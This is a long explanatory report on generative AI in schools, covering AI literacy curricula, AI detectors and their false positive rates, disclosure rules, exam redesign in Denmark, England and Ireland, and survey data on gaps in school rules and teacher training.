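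Teachers also have to understand AI, but only a minority of European teachers have had any training in it. A teacher who gives eight lessons a year and learned the material the week before could easily pass on misconceptions. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 publications and found that research on generative AI literacy is concentrated in universities, with much less on preparing school teachers.

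### Will the lessons go out of date?

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026) says that its first domain supports a foundation "that endures as technologies emerge". The arrival of generative AI has already tested that kind of claim once. Hossain and colleagues point out that the two most cited earlier frameworks, from 2020 and 2021, came out before ChatGPT. Those frameworks were written for systems that classify or predict, whose limited range of outputs let pupils form a stable picture of how the systems behave. Generative AI then brought new demands, such as writing prompts and spotting fluent falsehoods.

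Those frameworks were still partly useful. Pupils who had learned that AI systems find patterns in data, and can copy the biases in it, could apply this to ChatGPT, but the more specific knowledge of what the systems do became outdated.

The same will probably happen to parts of the 2026 framework. In one basic example, pupils match AI with summarising and search engines with research, but chatbots now search the web and search engines display AI summaries. The framework's list of knowledge also includes the claim that AI lacks critical thinking and originality. People already dispute this, and a pupil who learns it at ten may find it hard to defend at 18. In one short task in the PISA draft, students judge whether an image is AI-generated, which gets harder as image generators improve.

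A curriculum will last longer if it teaches how to check a claim and how to decide who should do a piece of work. Prompting techniques and lists of AI's weaknesses belong in materials that teachers can replace every year.

### Does judging AI depend on knowing the subject?

Critics of AI lessons argue that schools should spend the time on subjects such as history, because pupils need subject knowledge to judge a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot misdates the French Revolution by a decade, for example, a pupil needs to know some history to notice, and a course on AI does not teach that.

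The AILit Framework's own examples support the critics. Pupils judge the AI's mathematics by comparing it with a method they have learned, and its restaurant tips partly by what they know of their town. Results from PISA 2025 also support the critics. The OECD reports that almost two-thirds of students in its member countries reached the relevant level in computational problem solving, but only half did so and also had basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics. Students need to be able to follow two articles on the same event to check one against the other, and average reading scores fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, or about a year and a half of learning.

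Supporters of AI lessons can accept this and still argue that subject knowledge is not enough. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so even a well-educated adult needs a way to check answers on unfamiliar subjects. A pupil who knows history may still not know that a chatbot can invent a book, including its author and a page number. Somebody has to teach pupils this, though it takes one lesson rather than a course.

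The reply justifies a little teaching about AI, preferably within other subjects, where pupils know enough to catch the mistakes, but not taking many hours from reading or science. To test this directly, researchers could give some classes eight lessons about AI and others eight extra history lessons, then ask both groups to find the errors in chatbot answers about the history they had studied and about a topic new to everyone. If the AI classes did no better on the new topic, the critics would be right about how to spend the time.

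## Examinations, homework and cheating

A pupil who understands how chatbots fail can still hand in an essay that one wrote, and the teacher has to decide how much credit to give it. In the Chinese county study, AI users' homework improved while their exam results declined, so a teacher who judged them by homework alone would have thought they were making progress.

Schools and examination authorities have four main responses. They can try to detect AI-written work, require pupils to disclose their use of AI, supervise pupils while they work, or redesign the task so that a chatbot's answer is not enough.

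### Honest work, uninformative marks

Academic integrity means being honest about who did the work and keeping to the rules. Assessment validity means that a mark shows what the pupil can do. A pupil who submits a chatbot's essay on the causes of the First World War, with a note saying so, has been honest, but a mark for the essay would reflect what the chatbot can do, not what the pupil can.

A pupil can also break exam rules without making the mark inaccurate, for example by keeping a phone in a pocket throughout the exam. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, receives about 5,000 reports of malpractice a year, and almost half involve pupils taking phones or other devices into exams, according to its chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), in *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham*.

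Requiring pupils to disclose their use of AI mainly protects integrity, while supervising work and redesigning assessments mainly protect validity, or how well marks reflect what pupils can do. A school that treats AI purely as a problem of dishonesty may end up with pupils who are open about using it but whose marks are a poor measure of their ability.

### How many innocent pupils would a detector accuse?

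A language model tends to produce likely next words, so its writing is more predictable than most people's. Many detectors measure this predictability to estimate the probability that AI wrote a text. Some newer detectors are instead models trained on large numbers of human and AI texts.

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 80 AI-written essays and 18 honest ones, so nearly one accusation in five is false, even though the detector is wrong about only one honest essay in 50. The result depends heavily on how common cheating is:

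| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Honest essays wrongly flagged | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2% | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 20 | 2% | 16 | About 20 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 80 | 4 or 5 | 5% |

The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay a pupil writes. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a pupil who writes 20 honest essays has about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once. In practice the errors probably cluster, so a few pupils with a plain or formulaic style are flagged repeatedly.

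Early detectors were much worse than the one in this example. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and reported that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, those rates would lead to 26 correct accusations and 81 false ones. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. People with a smaller English vocabulary write more predictably, and those detectors flagged predictable text as AI-written.

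Detectors have improved since. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago found that the best commercial product they tested, Pangram, could keep its false positive rate to 0.5% or less and still catch most AI-written text. A detector that accurate is useful for deciding which essays to look at again.

A detector with a low average error rate can still have a high error rate for one group. If 200 of the 1,000 essays came from second-language writers, AI wrote a tenth of those, and the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the group's honest essays, it would flag 16 of the 20 AI-written essays and 18 of the 180 honest ones. A school should therefore ask a supplier for separate results for second-language writers of its pupils' age, because results from adults' test essays are a poor substitute.

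The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the UK's exam boards, acknowledges that the accuracy of AI detectors can vary with a writer's command of English. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) also warns that detectors give lower scores to AI text that a pupil has edited. JCQ suggests that a second detector may help, but two detectors that both measure predictability will often make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

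Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises exam boards to use AI detection tools as evidence but never as the sole basis for a decision. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) recommends that teachers who suspect AI misuse start by talking with the pupil and asking them to explain their thinking and how they did the work.

JCQ's published cases mostly follow this pattern. In one, a teacher noticed that two pupils' A level history coursework didn't match their usual writing. Detection software supported the suspicion, and both admitted using ChatGPT. One was disqualified from the whole A level, and the other lost all marks for the coursework.

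Bauckham writes that detected AI cases remain relatively few, but that teachers worry about the real extent of misuse. The low number is weak evidence of how much pupils use AI, because schools that don't check for it won't report any cases. In 2025, students lost an entire GCSE or A level in 1,125 malpractice cases, but that figure covers all kinds of malpractice, not only those involving AI.

### Disclosure and its incentives

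JCQ lets students use AI in some coursework if they acknowledge it. They must name the tool, give the date they used it, briefly explain how they used it, and keep a non-editable copy of their questions and its answers. They get no credit for anything the AI did, so an essay that properly acknowledges ChatGPT can follow the rules and still earn few marks.

Withholding marks for passages that students disclose as AI-written protects validity, but it gives students a reason to hide their use of AI, because they keep the marks unless somebody notices. This incentive grows as detection gets weaker. Giving full credit for disclosed AI work would remove it, but the marks would then measure the AI's work instead of the student's.

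The International Baccalaureate, which offers its diploma through schools in many countries, took a similar position in early 2023. It declined to ban ChatGPT, but students must credit any AI text they use rather than present it as their own.

Pupils can also break disclosure rules without realising that they are using AI. One A level art student researched in their own language and translated the notes into English with DeepL, an AI translation tool, without acknowledging it. The student said they had not known that DeepL used AI, and received zero for the component. In a trial mathematics exam for adults, Denmark allowed candidates to use translation programs but not ChatGPT. If an exam is meant to test mathematics, translating the questions does not make the mark less accurate. The art case is less clear, because the exam board could no longer tell which ideas were the student's own.

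### The AI Assessment Scale

A teacher can reduce such misunderstandings by stating in advance what is allowed. The AI Assessment Scale, by Perkins, Furze and colleagues, gives teachers five labels for this purpose:

1. **No AI.** Pupils work without it, usually under supervision.
2. **AI planning.** They may use it for ideas and outlines, but not for the final text.
3. **AI collaboration.** They may use it for drafting and feedback, and must evaluate and change what it produces.
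4. **Full AI.** They may use it throughout and direct it towards the goal.
5. **AI exploration.** They use it creatively to solve a new kind of problem.

A good course could include several of the levels, because they are not a ranking. A 14-year-old who wants to know whether a chatbot may help plan an essay would get a much clearer answer from the scale than from most national guidance.

There is little evidence that the AI Assessment Scale changes students' conduct. After a pilot at British University Vietnam, its designers reported fewer misconduct cases involving AI, a 5.9% rise in attainment and a 33.3% rise in module pass rates, but the pilot had no comparison group. Misconduct cases would fall even if students behaved as before, because teachers now permitted some of what they had previously punished. The higher marks could reflect AI's help with the work rather than better learning.

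*Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) makes the more basic objection that scales of this kind change the instructions but not the task. A pupil working at home on an "AI planning" essay can ask for the whole essay, and the teacher cannot tell whether AI was used only for planning. The scale is useful for pupils who want to follow the rules and for teachers who have not decided what a task should test, but it cannot make marks for unsupervised work trustworthy.

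### Agents that do the coursework

Until recently, a pupil using a chatbot to cheat had to copy each question into it and copy the answer back out. An AI agent can carry out a multi-step task by itself. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, both released in 2025, are web browsers with an agent built in. If a pupil is logged in to the school's learning platform, the agent can open the assignment, read the material, answer the quiz and submit it.

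AI agents undermine several safeguards. A text detector is useless for a multiple-choice quiz. Problems that pupils cannot paste into a chatbot, such as the graph problems on the ALEKS platform, no longer help much because an agent can control the mouse.

Agents also weaken evidence about how a pupil worked. JCQ recommends that teachers examine intermediate stages of coursework to check that the final version follows naturally from earlier ones. But an agent can produce a rough plan, a flawed draft and a plausible series of corrections. A file's editing history is also weak evidence, because an agent can type into the document slowly, as a pupil would.

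Platforms can block known AI agents, but an agent that uses the pupil's own browser and login is hard to tell apart from the pupil. Unsupervised online coursework can still be good practice for pupils who do it themselves, but it has become very weak evidence of what a particular pupil knows. A school that wants to count it towards a grade needs to see or question the pupil at some point.

### Supervised exams can fail too

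A government can have chatbots restricted during an exam that everyone sits at the same time, such as the gaokao, China's university entrance examination. During the June 2025 gaokao, several Chinese AI companies switched off their chatbots' ability to answer questions from photographs, Bloomberg reported. This inconveniences every other user, but only for a few days. It would not prevent cheating on coursework that pupils write over several months, or cheating with a model running on someone's own computer.

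Supervision also depends on competent staff. In another JCQ case, an examiner noticed American spellings and unusually sophisticated ideas in a GCSE religious studies candidate's typed exam. The candidate denied using AI but lost the marks for the affected components. An investigation found that the school had not disabled internet access on the word processor.

Students can also submit AI-written work in a supervised assessment if they are allowed notes. One criminology student copied out a section of AI-written notes word for word.

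Wearable devices are making exams harder to supervise, though an exam hall is still far easier to secure than a student's home. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent on 18 November, Bauckham told exam boards to have invigilators trained by the summer 2027 exams to spot misuse of these devices.

### Denmark's exams with and without AI

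In April 2024 a Danish expert group recommended new types of exam, some with digital tools and some without. The education ministry's agency for quality has since tried out several of them.

Its marketing exam for business students replaces a supervised written paper and a separate oral exam. Students write a project report, alone or in groups, and may use generative AI. They then defend the report in an oral exam, where examiners also judge how they worked. Each student gets an individual mark.

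*Evaluering af prøveforsøg* (Strandby, Kjer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the trial at ten schools. Seven in ten students said the exam had worked well for them. Teachers reported no difficulty assessing students who had used AI, and thought they could judge students' abilities better than in the ordinary exam. Some said in interviews that the format spared them the stress of suspecting students of cheating.

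The average mark was at least one point higher than in the ordinary exams of 2023 and 2024 at the same schools. Danish grades run from −3 to 12, and the middle grades are three points apart. Strandby and colleagues could not determine the cause of the increase, and they advise the ministry to consider this before making the exam permanent. One possible explanation is that AI improved the reports and examiners gave students credit for the improvement.

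AI may not be the reason marks rose. In the adult mathematics trial, they also rose by about a point, although candidates could not use ChatGPT and took part of the exam on paper. Both trials included an oral exam based on a realistic task, a format that may suit more students or lead examiners to mark more generously. To find the cause, the ministry could ask independent examiners to mark recordings of both kinds of exam without knowing the students' original grades.

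A trial in upper secondary English separates work with AI from work without it. STUK's *Forsøg med prøverne i engelsk A (stx)* (2025) sets out the plan for summer 2026, with places for up to 15 schools and marks that counted:

- In the first part of the written exam, students answer grammar questions and write a short text with pen and paper, without aids.
- In the second part, they write an essay in a digital text box that does not let them paste text or check spelling.
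- For the oral exam, they have 60 minutes to prepare with any aid, including generative AI, but may not communicate with anyone.

AI could easily write the seven-minute presentation that opens the oral. Students then have to read aloud, analyse and discuss an extract that the examiner chooses from those they have studied. The mark should therefore depend much more on what they understand than on what they prepared.

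In August 2026 the Danish government required an oral defence of all exams that students write at home, according to Orie's *Danish high schoolers will have to verbally defend written assignments* (2026). TechRepublic's *Denmark Adds Oral Defenses to Curb AI Cheating in High Schools* (2026) reports that the change affects a major assignment that about 9,000 students take each year.

Danish educators disagree about how much AI these exams should permit. The upper secondary schools' association, Danske Gymnasier, had proposed a trial in which students declare their use of AI in a major assignment and reflect on it in the oral exam (*5 forslag til hvordan AI imødegås i gymnasiet*, 2025). The broadcaster KQ2 reported that the teachers' union also wants declarations but wants students to prepare for oral exams without AI. The English trial allows them to use AI in that preparation.

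An oral defence shows whether students understand the work, though not whether they wrote it. Someone who studies a chatbot's essay carefully enough to defend it has learned something about the subject, but may still be unable to write an essay. Denmark's mixture of formats makes sense because the pen-and-paper part tests the writing.

### England and Ireland disagree about coursework

England already relies heavily on exams. Most of its remaining extended coursework is in A levels, where essays count for 20% of the marks in history and English, according to Schools Week. Bauckham told the newspaper in spring 2026 that scrapping such work could "never be off the table". In July he planned to announce that written coursework in reformed qualifications would face "far, far more scrutiny", according to Dyson's *More scrutiny of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*.

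In a November letter, Ofqual told exam boards it would soon propose changes to the coursework in A level history and the three English A levels, because it is increasingly hard to tell whether extended writing done unsupervised is the student's own. Its April advice treats essays, images and code as more vulnerable than live performances and physical objects, which AI cannot produce as easily.

Ireland has increased the weight of projects. In the reformed subjects of its Leaving Certificate, which schools began teaching in September 2025, work completed before the written exam counts for at least 40% of the marks. The aim is to assess a wider range of skills and reduce the pressure of a single set of exams. A science investigation that a teacher watches in the laboratory is fairly safe from AI, but the written report is not, so the risk of cheating depends largely on how much of the report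 students write in class.

### What a return to exams would cost

JCQ values coursework because it lets students show skills that timed exams cannot assess. A historian spends weeks finding sources, abandoning weak ideas and revising an argument, which is impossible in a two-hour exam. Ofqual similarly says that students cannot show how well they research online if they have no internet access.

The Danish English trial gives some idea of how much writing would be lost. Its essay is 750 to 1,000 words long, down from 900 to 1,200, partly because students have fewer aids. The cut is modest, but students already wrote this essay under exam conditions. A level history coursework, which runs to several thousand words, would shrink far more.

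AI is pushing more assessment into exam halls, but Ofqual wants pupils to spend less time there. On 30 November 2026 it proposed a cap on exam times for reformed GCSEs, which could save the average pupil two and a half to three hours in total (Ofqual, 2026). The cap would not apply to A levels.

Oral exams take up teachers' time. A 20-minute defence with two examiners for each of the 9,000 Danish students would take 6,000 examiner hours a year, not counting preparation. In England, where tens of thousands of students take A level history each year, exam boards would also have to make sure that examiners in different schools applied the same standard.

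Supporters of coursework often say exams are unfair to poorer pupils and those with special educational needs. Ofqual research from the pandemic found "little evidence" that coursework affected these groups' results, FE Week reported. Averages can hide individual pupils who do much worse under time pressure, but the finding weakens the claim that abolishing coursework would widen gaps between groups. The research also predates ChatGPT. Unsupervised coursework now favours pupils who are willing to cheat, and perhaps those who can pay for a better model, so it is not clearly fairer than exams.

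There is a strong case for supervising more of the work that counts towards high-stakes grades. The case for dropping long projects altogether is much weaker, since teachers can supervise the writing over several lessons and question pupils about their research. An exam board could also report a project separately from the exam grade, as England already does for practical work in A level sciences. Universities would then know which result came from supervised work, although pupils would probably put less effort into a project that did not count towards their grade.

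## The gap between the technology and teaching practice

The Danish government began to require an oral defence of exams that students write at home in August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT came out. Because of delays like this, people often say that the gap between AI and teaching practice is widening. Nobody can check that without specifying which gap they mean, and there are at least three:

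- The rules gap is the difference between how many pupils use AI for schoolwork and how many know what their school allows.
- The training gap is the difference between how many teachers use AI at work and how many have had any training in it.
- The curriculum gap is the difference between what AI tools can do now and what they could do when officials wrote the curriculum or designed the exam.

Surveys can measure the rules gap and the training gap. The curriculum gap is easier to measure in months.

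### What pupils do and what schools have told them

UNESCO's finding that fewer than 10% of schools and universities had guidance on generative AI is the best-known figure on school rules, but also one of the weakest. In the survey invitation, Saito, a UNESCO coordinator, promised fewer than ten questions and asked for answers by 19 May 2023. UNESCO (2023) published the result a week later, when ChatGPT was not quite six months old, so the figure shows only that most institutions had not yet responded to ChatGPT.

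UNESCO sent its 2025 survey to the holders of its university chairs and the coordinators of its university networks, not to schools. Nearly two-thirds of the institutions had guidance or were developing it, according to EdCentral's *UNESCO survey*. An OECD report cites a 2025 UNESCO survey, probably the same one, in which only 19% of universities had a formal AI policy (Media & Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*). Because both figures are for higher education, neither shows whether schools have improved since 2023.

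The United States has the most data on schools. About half of its middle and high schools have an AI policy, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI statistics. Only 36% of students call their school's policy extremely clear, and 47% have wanted to use AI for schoolwork but were unsure whether it was allowed.

The most quoted number in that report, that 6% of teachers call their school's policy clear, appears in its list of highlights. The chapter itself says that teachers reported clear, comprehensive policies at only 6% of schools, which counts a school with no policy as a school without a clear one. If half of schools have a policy, roughly one policy in eight would then be clear and comprehensive, which is still poor but twice the share that the highlights suggest.

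Estimates of how many American pupils use AI for schoolwork also vary. Three surveys from 2025 put the share at 50%, 54% and 84%, though the 84% figure covered only high school students. In 2026 Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era*, a national survey of just over 1,000 teenagers, found that 70% used AI for schoolwork. Only 27% said a teacher had ever talked with them about using it safely. Memon and colleagues report that 35% of respondents in the same survey did not understand their school's rules on AI.

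Common Sense Media also measured how many teenagers got round school blocks on AI tools, which critics of the 2023 network blocks could only infer. Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to a personal device. The other 41% did not, although some may have opened a different tool. A block that is easy to get round may therefore still deter some pupils, but not most.

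European surveys cover students' use of AI better than the rules on it. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that AI use averages 72% among more than 25,000 young people in 17 countries. In Flanders, half of secondary students use AI for schoolwork several times a week or more, and only 7% never do, according to a student union survey reported in The Brussels Times' *Most students use AI for schoolwork, study shows* (2026). British teenagers are unclear about which uses are appropriate, according to Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (2026), which covers almost 4,000 pupils aged 13 to 18.

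### Teachers' use and teachers' training

In the OECD's TALIS 2024 survey, 37% of lower secondary teachers had used AI for their job, and 57% agreed that it helps to write or improve lesson plans. A larger share, 72%, believed AI could harm academic integrity by letting students pass off its work as their own, though this figure reflects teachers' concern rather than how often students cheat. About 30% of EU teachers had had training on AI. Compared with the 37% who had used it, this suggests a fairly small training gap in 2024, although the two averages cover different groups of countries.

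*Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports that about six in ten American teachers use AI for work. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026, only 18% had received formal guidance on AI from administrators. Another 48% had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had received none.

The gaps in guidance are largest where AI affects pupils most directly. Sixty-nine percent of teachers had received no guidance on using AI for individual tutoring, and 58% had received none on using it for grading and feedback. New York City forbids teachers to grade with AI, and the EU classifies automated grading as high-risk, but most American teachers have to decide for themselves. Most teachers who get guidance on a task say it neither encourages nor discourages using AI.

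Estimates of how many teachers have had AI training depend on what counts as training. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 85% of American teachers had used AI in 2024–25, and about half had received some training or information about it from someone at their school, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Gallup asked only about training, and 68% of teachers said they had received none that year, KTVZ reported. Much of the difference may be due to the first survey's broader question, which could cover even a brief talk in a staff meeting.

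*Teachers Pinpoint What's Missing in Professional Development About AI* (Langreo, 2026) reports that most American educators had received some professional development on AI by November 2026. Another report that month, *Survey* (Rubin), found that four in ten teachers had received no training. The two findings are compatible and together put the trained share at around 60%. *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026) reports that most teacher education programmes now also offer at least some instruction on AI. In either case, the training could be as little as a single session.

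### From ChatGPT to PISA 2029, in months

| Months after ChatGPT's release | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | UNESCO publishes its survey of schools and universities |
| 7 | Japan issues temporary guidelines |
| 9 | Oregon publishes the first American state guidance, and UNESCO its global guidance |
| About 14 | Half of the 18 governments in the OECD's comparison have guidance |
| About 30 | Denmark publishes recommendations for primary and lower secondary schools |
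| 33 | Compulsory AI lessons begin in Beijing |
| 43 | The European Commission and the OECD publish their final AI literacy framework |
| 73 to 85 | Pupils take PISA 2029, with its test of media and AI literacy |
| About 93 | The OECD publishes the results, if it keeps to the schedule of PISA 2025 |

After ChatGPT came out, governments took a little over a year to write advice and close to three years to change what schools must teach. They will take more than six years to test it internationally, in PISA 2029. The pupils who take that test were about nine years old when ChatGPT was released.

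In autumn 2026 the leading AI companies were releasing new models every few weeks. At that pace, dozens will appear between the first draft of the PISA 2029 framework and the test.

Counting releases exaggerates the problem, however. A school that forbids AI in graded essays does not need a new rule when a model writes better essays. Releases matter to schools when they let pupils do something new, such as photograph a worksheet and get the answers, or have an agent complete an online quiz. These are much rarer, perhaps one every year or two. Education systems could update guidance that often, but not a curriculum or an international test.

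### Is the gap widening?

In Gallup surveys of American teachers, 19% worked at a school with an AI policy in 2025, and 18% had received formal guidance in 2026. These figures do not show whether anything changed between the two years, because the questions were different and a school can have a policy that its teachers have never seen.

A few data series allow a comparison. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports on a youth survey by the research institute RAND. K-12 Dive gives the figures for school pupils, and Stanford HAI gives those for universities.

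| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American middle school pupils who use AI for homework | 30% (May 2025) | 46% (December 2025) |
| American high school pupils who use AI for homework | 49% (May 2025) | 63% (December 2025) |
| American states with guidance on AI in schools | 2 (September 2023) | 35 (August 2026) |
| University students in 15 countries who have used generative AI for their studies | 40% (2023) | 80% (2025) |
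| UK students who think their university's policy on AI in assessment is clear | 64% (2024) | 80% (2025) |

The gap between American pupils' use of AI and school rules on it probably widened in 2025. Use rose by about 15 percentage points in seven months, and at the end of that period only about one in three pupils reported a schoolwide rule on AI and homework. Rules would have had to spread very quickly to keep up, but no earlier figure exists to show whether they did. According to MeriTalk, the December sample was 1,214 people aged 12 to 29, so the middle school and high school groups were much smaller, and the exact size of the rise in each is uncertain.

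The training gap in the United States has followed a different course. RAND found that a quarter of English, mathematics and science teachers used AI tools in 2023–24. *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*, from eSchool News, reports that RAND's later surveys showed use by teachers and students growing by more than 15 percentage points within one to two years. But educators' use then held steady in the year to November 2026, according to Langreo (2026) in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*. If more teachers are getting training while the number who use AI stays level, the gap is narrowing, although this measure doesn't account for how much training each teacher receives.

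The rules gap will also stop widening at some point, because use cannot exceed 100%. Universities are close to that limit, with 95% of UK undergraduates using AI. Any new policy there narrows the gap, and students have quickly come to see the policies as clearer. Schools may well follow a few years later.

In 2023 most American schools had no rules. By 2026 there were plenty of official texts, but many had not reached classrooms. Thirty-five states had guidance and 79% of districts had guidelines, yet only about half of schools had a policy, a third of pupils knew of a schoolwide rule on homework, and 18% of teachers had received formal guidance. These figures come from different surveys, so they should not be subtracted from one another, but they fall at nearly every level from the state to the classroom. Another state document would do little to help the pupils who did not report a schoolwide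 rule. According to Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, these pupils said there was none, did not know, or said it depended on the teacher.

Outside the United States, too few surveys of schools have been repeated to identify a trend. EU Kids Online (2026) used data from 2025 to map children's use of generative AI in 20 European countries. These data would be a good baseline if researchers ask the same questions again.

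### Why schools are slow

Curricula change slowly by design. The computer science standards that most American states treat as a model date from 2017. The teachers' association that writes them planned to release a new version in summer 2026, which states would then have to adopt. Of the 45 states with computer science standards in January 2026, 29 included a little AI, usually only in high school, and ten did not mention it. Stanford HAI expects most states to adopt similar AI standards by about 2031. Even then, the standards would reach few students directly, since only 6.1% of students in the 42 states with data took computer science in 2024–25.

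Teaching practice changes slowly for good reasons. Teachers improve a lesson by teaching it several times, and exam boards need stable content to compare grades from year to year. A curriculum that changed with every new kind of AI tool would be worse than one a few years out of date.

Training depends on money and priorities. In 2023–24, more than 90% of a large sample of American superintendents agreed that AI would transform education within five years, but only just over a third planned to train or support teachers in using it. By the end of 2025, only five states had set aside money for training teachers in AI. Stanford HAI found no state standards for what such training should contain.

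In some districts, school leaders interviewed for *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) were focusing more on getting teachers to use AI than on writing policies for pupils, mainly because they thought AI could make teachers' jobs easier. This was a reasonable way to help overworked staff, but it left pupils, whose use was growing fastest, without clear rules.

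Lack of money does not fully explain the gap. International schools often charge high fees, and many use AI tools such as Gemini, but few routinely assess the risks or involve their boards in decisions about AI strategy, according to Tes' *International schools are adopting AI at pace* (2026).

Research is also slow. A ministry that waited for a trial of the latest model would never act, because the model would be out of date before the results came in. How well a particular chatbot explains algebra can change in months, but some findings stay relevant for longer. For example, pupils who copy answers will probably learn little whichever model wrote them.

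Officials wrote many early rules for chatbots that pupils open in a browser and copy text from. For example, rules that require pupils to keep a copy of their questions and the chatbot's answers suit a short conversation much better than an AI agent that has taken hundreds of steps.

Teachers' knowledge can go out of date in the same way, and so can tests of it. In *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026) asked teachers what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and answering it. About a fifth said it looks up the answer on the internet or in a database, which the researchers counted as a misconception. That answer was wrong in 2022, but chatbots now often search the web before they answer.

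### Where the curriculum is ahead of the technology

Indonesia's government planned to add AI and coding to the national curriculum from the 2025–26 school year, but about 65% of schools reportedly lack stable internet and 35% lack reliable electricity. Many of these schools therefore cannot run lessons that depend on a chatbot.

The training gap is also large. Indonesia's education ministry reported in 2025 that 2,915 facilitators had trained 62,898 teachers, fewer than 2% of the country's almost 3.9 million. At that rate, training everyone once would take about 61 years. The ministry spread the places across nearly a fifth of the country's schools, with little more than one teacher in each, which could work if those teachers have time to train their colleagues.

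Aji and colleagues received answers from 132 teachers between September and November 2025, and excluded two who appeared to have used AI to write them. Nearly 70% of the remaining teachers described ChatGPT only vaguely, as something that processes instructions and replies. The teachers knew the risks to learning and honesty well, but still found AI acceptable because it saved effort. Most taught in West Java, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks and an online form, so teachers in schools without internet were less likely to take part. The situation across Indonesia could therefore be worse.

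The OECD recommends that governments provide alternatives where digital divides persist, along with AI resources that match the curriculum and continuing training for teachers. One alternative is to teach about AI without computers, for example by having a pupil play a robot that follows rules. This would let an Indonesian school without power teach part of the new curriculum now. But many of its older pupils may have phones, and pupils at a school without internet can still copy homework from a chatbot in the evening, so poor connectivity delays the use of AI in lessons more than the need for rules.

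### Would the proposed remedies work?

Governments can write principles that are not tied to specific products. For a graded essay, a rule that pupils must write the text themselves, without software that drafts or rewrites it, covers more than a ban on ChatGPT. It also applies to Gemini, drafting buttons and AI agents, and will probably apply to later tools. It still leaves hard cases, such as translation tools, which a school can settle with a list of examples that it updates every year.

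Principles can also be so general that they stay true without helping teachers decide what to allow. Australia's 2023 statement that AI should support critical thinking will still be true in 2035, but a teacher cannot use it to decide whether a pupil may plan an essay with a chatbot. The rules that last longest while still settling such questions describe what the pupil must do unaided in a particular task.

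A fixed review date helps only if somebody has to act on it. Australia's first review came about eight months late, and most American state documents promise no regular reviews. An expiry date is stronger because the rule lapses if officials do nothing. When New York City's one-year moratorium ends, officials will have to renew it, change it or let pupils use AI again. Expiry dates suit bans and permissions, but they would be dangerous for privacy rules, because pupils would lose their protection if officials missed the deadline.

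Protected training time has the best chance of narrowing the training gap, since many teachers have had to learn in their own time. In Gallup's 2025 survey, roughly half of the teachers without training, or about a third of all teachers, had taught themselves to use AI. Schools may recover the time they set aside for training. Science teachers in the English trial saved 25 minutes a week after getting ChatGPT and a guide to using it. If a six-hour training day produced the same saving, teachers would recover those hours in about 15 weeks. This assumes that the saving lasts and that teachers would not have achieved it without the training, neither of which the trial tested.

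Saving time is also too narrow a goal. The Turkish secondary teachers who got a chatbot for planning and marking did not raise their pupils' average scores, and their pupils' motivation fell. The surveys suggest that training should instead start with grading, tutoring and telling pupils how they may use AI. Schools would have to repeat the training, because a course from 2023 would not have mentioned AI agents.

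Who does the training also matters. The American Federation of Teachers, a large union, has set up an academy with major AI developers that aims to train 400,000 teachers. *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes the academy's first session, in New York in March 2026. The developers can pay for training that states have mostly not funded. But they also benefit if teachers use their products more, so schools would need independent advice on when not to use AI.

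Delaying use until teachers are ready, as Norway intends to do in grades 8 to 10, narrows the training gap. The effect on the rules gap depends on pupils' age. In the 2024 Swiss survey, only about 9% of primary pupils used generative AI at home each week, so keeping it out of lessons prevents a large share of their potential use. Among teenagers, most use is already outside the school's control, so delaying it in lessons means they keep using chatbots but get less advice on how to use them.

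Delaying pupils' own use of AI also has a political drawback. In a September 2026 poll by the National Parents Union, an American advocacy group, 77% of parents wanted public schools to teach pupils to use AI tools effectively, and 85% supported teaching them about AI safety. Schools can still teach AI safety during a delay, and they can teach much of effective use by having the teacher operate the tool. A government that delays use without teaching either will leave pupils to learn about AI from each other and from the companies that sell it.
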